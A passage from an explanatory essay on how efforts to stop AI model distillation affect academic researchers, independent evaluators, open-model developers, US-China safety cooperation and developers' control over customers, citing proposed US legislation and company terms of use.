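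Academics also lose material. Toner writes that researchers, including academics, commonly distil commercial models, and that most people accept this if the result doesn't compete with the original. Google now hides Gemini's full traces, so another team could not use a newer Gemini model to build something like s1 in the same way.

Independent testing can also look like distillation. A thorough evaluation sends a model thousands of similar requests about one ability, and the tester may ask it to explain its reasoning. Anthropic looks for much the same pattern to detect distillation. Developers can exempt testers they know, but testers then depend on the goodwill of the companies they are supposed to check. Toner warns that many measures against distillation will probably flag legitimate activity.

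American open-model builders worried a great deal about terms of use in 2022 and 2023, according to Interconnects. The worry faded in 2024, and by February 2026 no company had acted against a smaller developer. OpenAI's new policies could revive the worry because they cover grading and data selection, which are now routine parts of building a model.

Learning from Chinese models instead could also become risky. Zhou reports that section 1651 of the Senate's proposed defence bill would bar the military from using certain Chinese models and any models "substantially derived" from them, including by distillation. If the bill passed in that form, Thinking Machines might have to show that its use of Kimi data had not made Inkling a derivative. Contracts could therefore prevent a small developer from learning from American models, while its customers' rules discourage it from learning from Chinese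 ones. Tan's proposal to let smaller American developers copy the leaders openly would remove only the contractual obstacle.

### Secrecy and talks with China

Fear of copying gives companies a respectable reason to publish less. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed training method could help a rival more than thousands of a chatbot's answers would. But to judge whether AI development is becoming dangerous, the public needs the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

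Toner argues that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse for withholding information. She wants them to explain why they think their precautions are sufficient, and she wants legal protection for employees who report dangers. Neither measure requires a company to reveal its architecture or training data.

The dispute may also make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. The security agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which extends the accusation from companies to the government. House bill 8283 would require updated reports on offenders every year for three years, repeating the accusation each time. Amodei wants both a crackdown on distillation and coordination with China on slowing AI, and Beijing has already reacted with hostility to that combination.

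The United States could use its restrictions in a negotiation, for example by relaxing some controls on computing power in return for verified limits on dangerous models. But China would have to trust the United States to keep the agreement, and to value the concession more than its independence from American technology.

### More control over customers

Copying weakens a developer's control over a capability, and trying to prevent it can give the developer more power over its users. If any answer could be used to train a rival model, the developer has a reason to ask who its customers are, what they are building and whether they are reselling access. It also has a reason to hide more of the model's work and to watch for suspicious patterns across many accounts.

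Restrictions meant to prevent copying mainly affect people who use the original model and obey its terms. Someone who wants to avoid them can download an open-weight copy, which may lack both the restrictions and the safeguards. A law-abiding researcher could therefore lose access to Claude's reasoning while a criminal uses a model trained on it.

OpenAI's ban on building substitutes also protects its market position. A general-purpose model can help with almost any kind of software, including another AI model, so the ban lets OpenAI restrict customers who might become competitors. House bill 8283 would let the government sanction foreign companies for violating similar contract terms. A company like OpenAI could then expand what the government punishes by rewriting its own terms.

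Even if copying weren't a concern, developers would check accounts and monitor requests to stop people from using their models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and these checks can protect the public. A ban on helping to build competing models is harder to justify on safety grounds, especially when the competing model is harmless.

Open-weight models also limit how much a developer can restrict its customers. If OpenAI hides too much reasoning or blocks too many legitimate requests, some customers can switch to Kimi or GLM, which they can run themselves. This option is less useful to customers who need the best model, and the proposed restrictions on Chinese models and their derivatives could take it away from government contractors.
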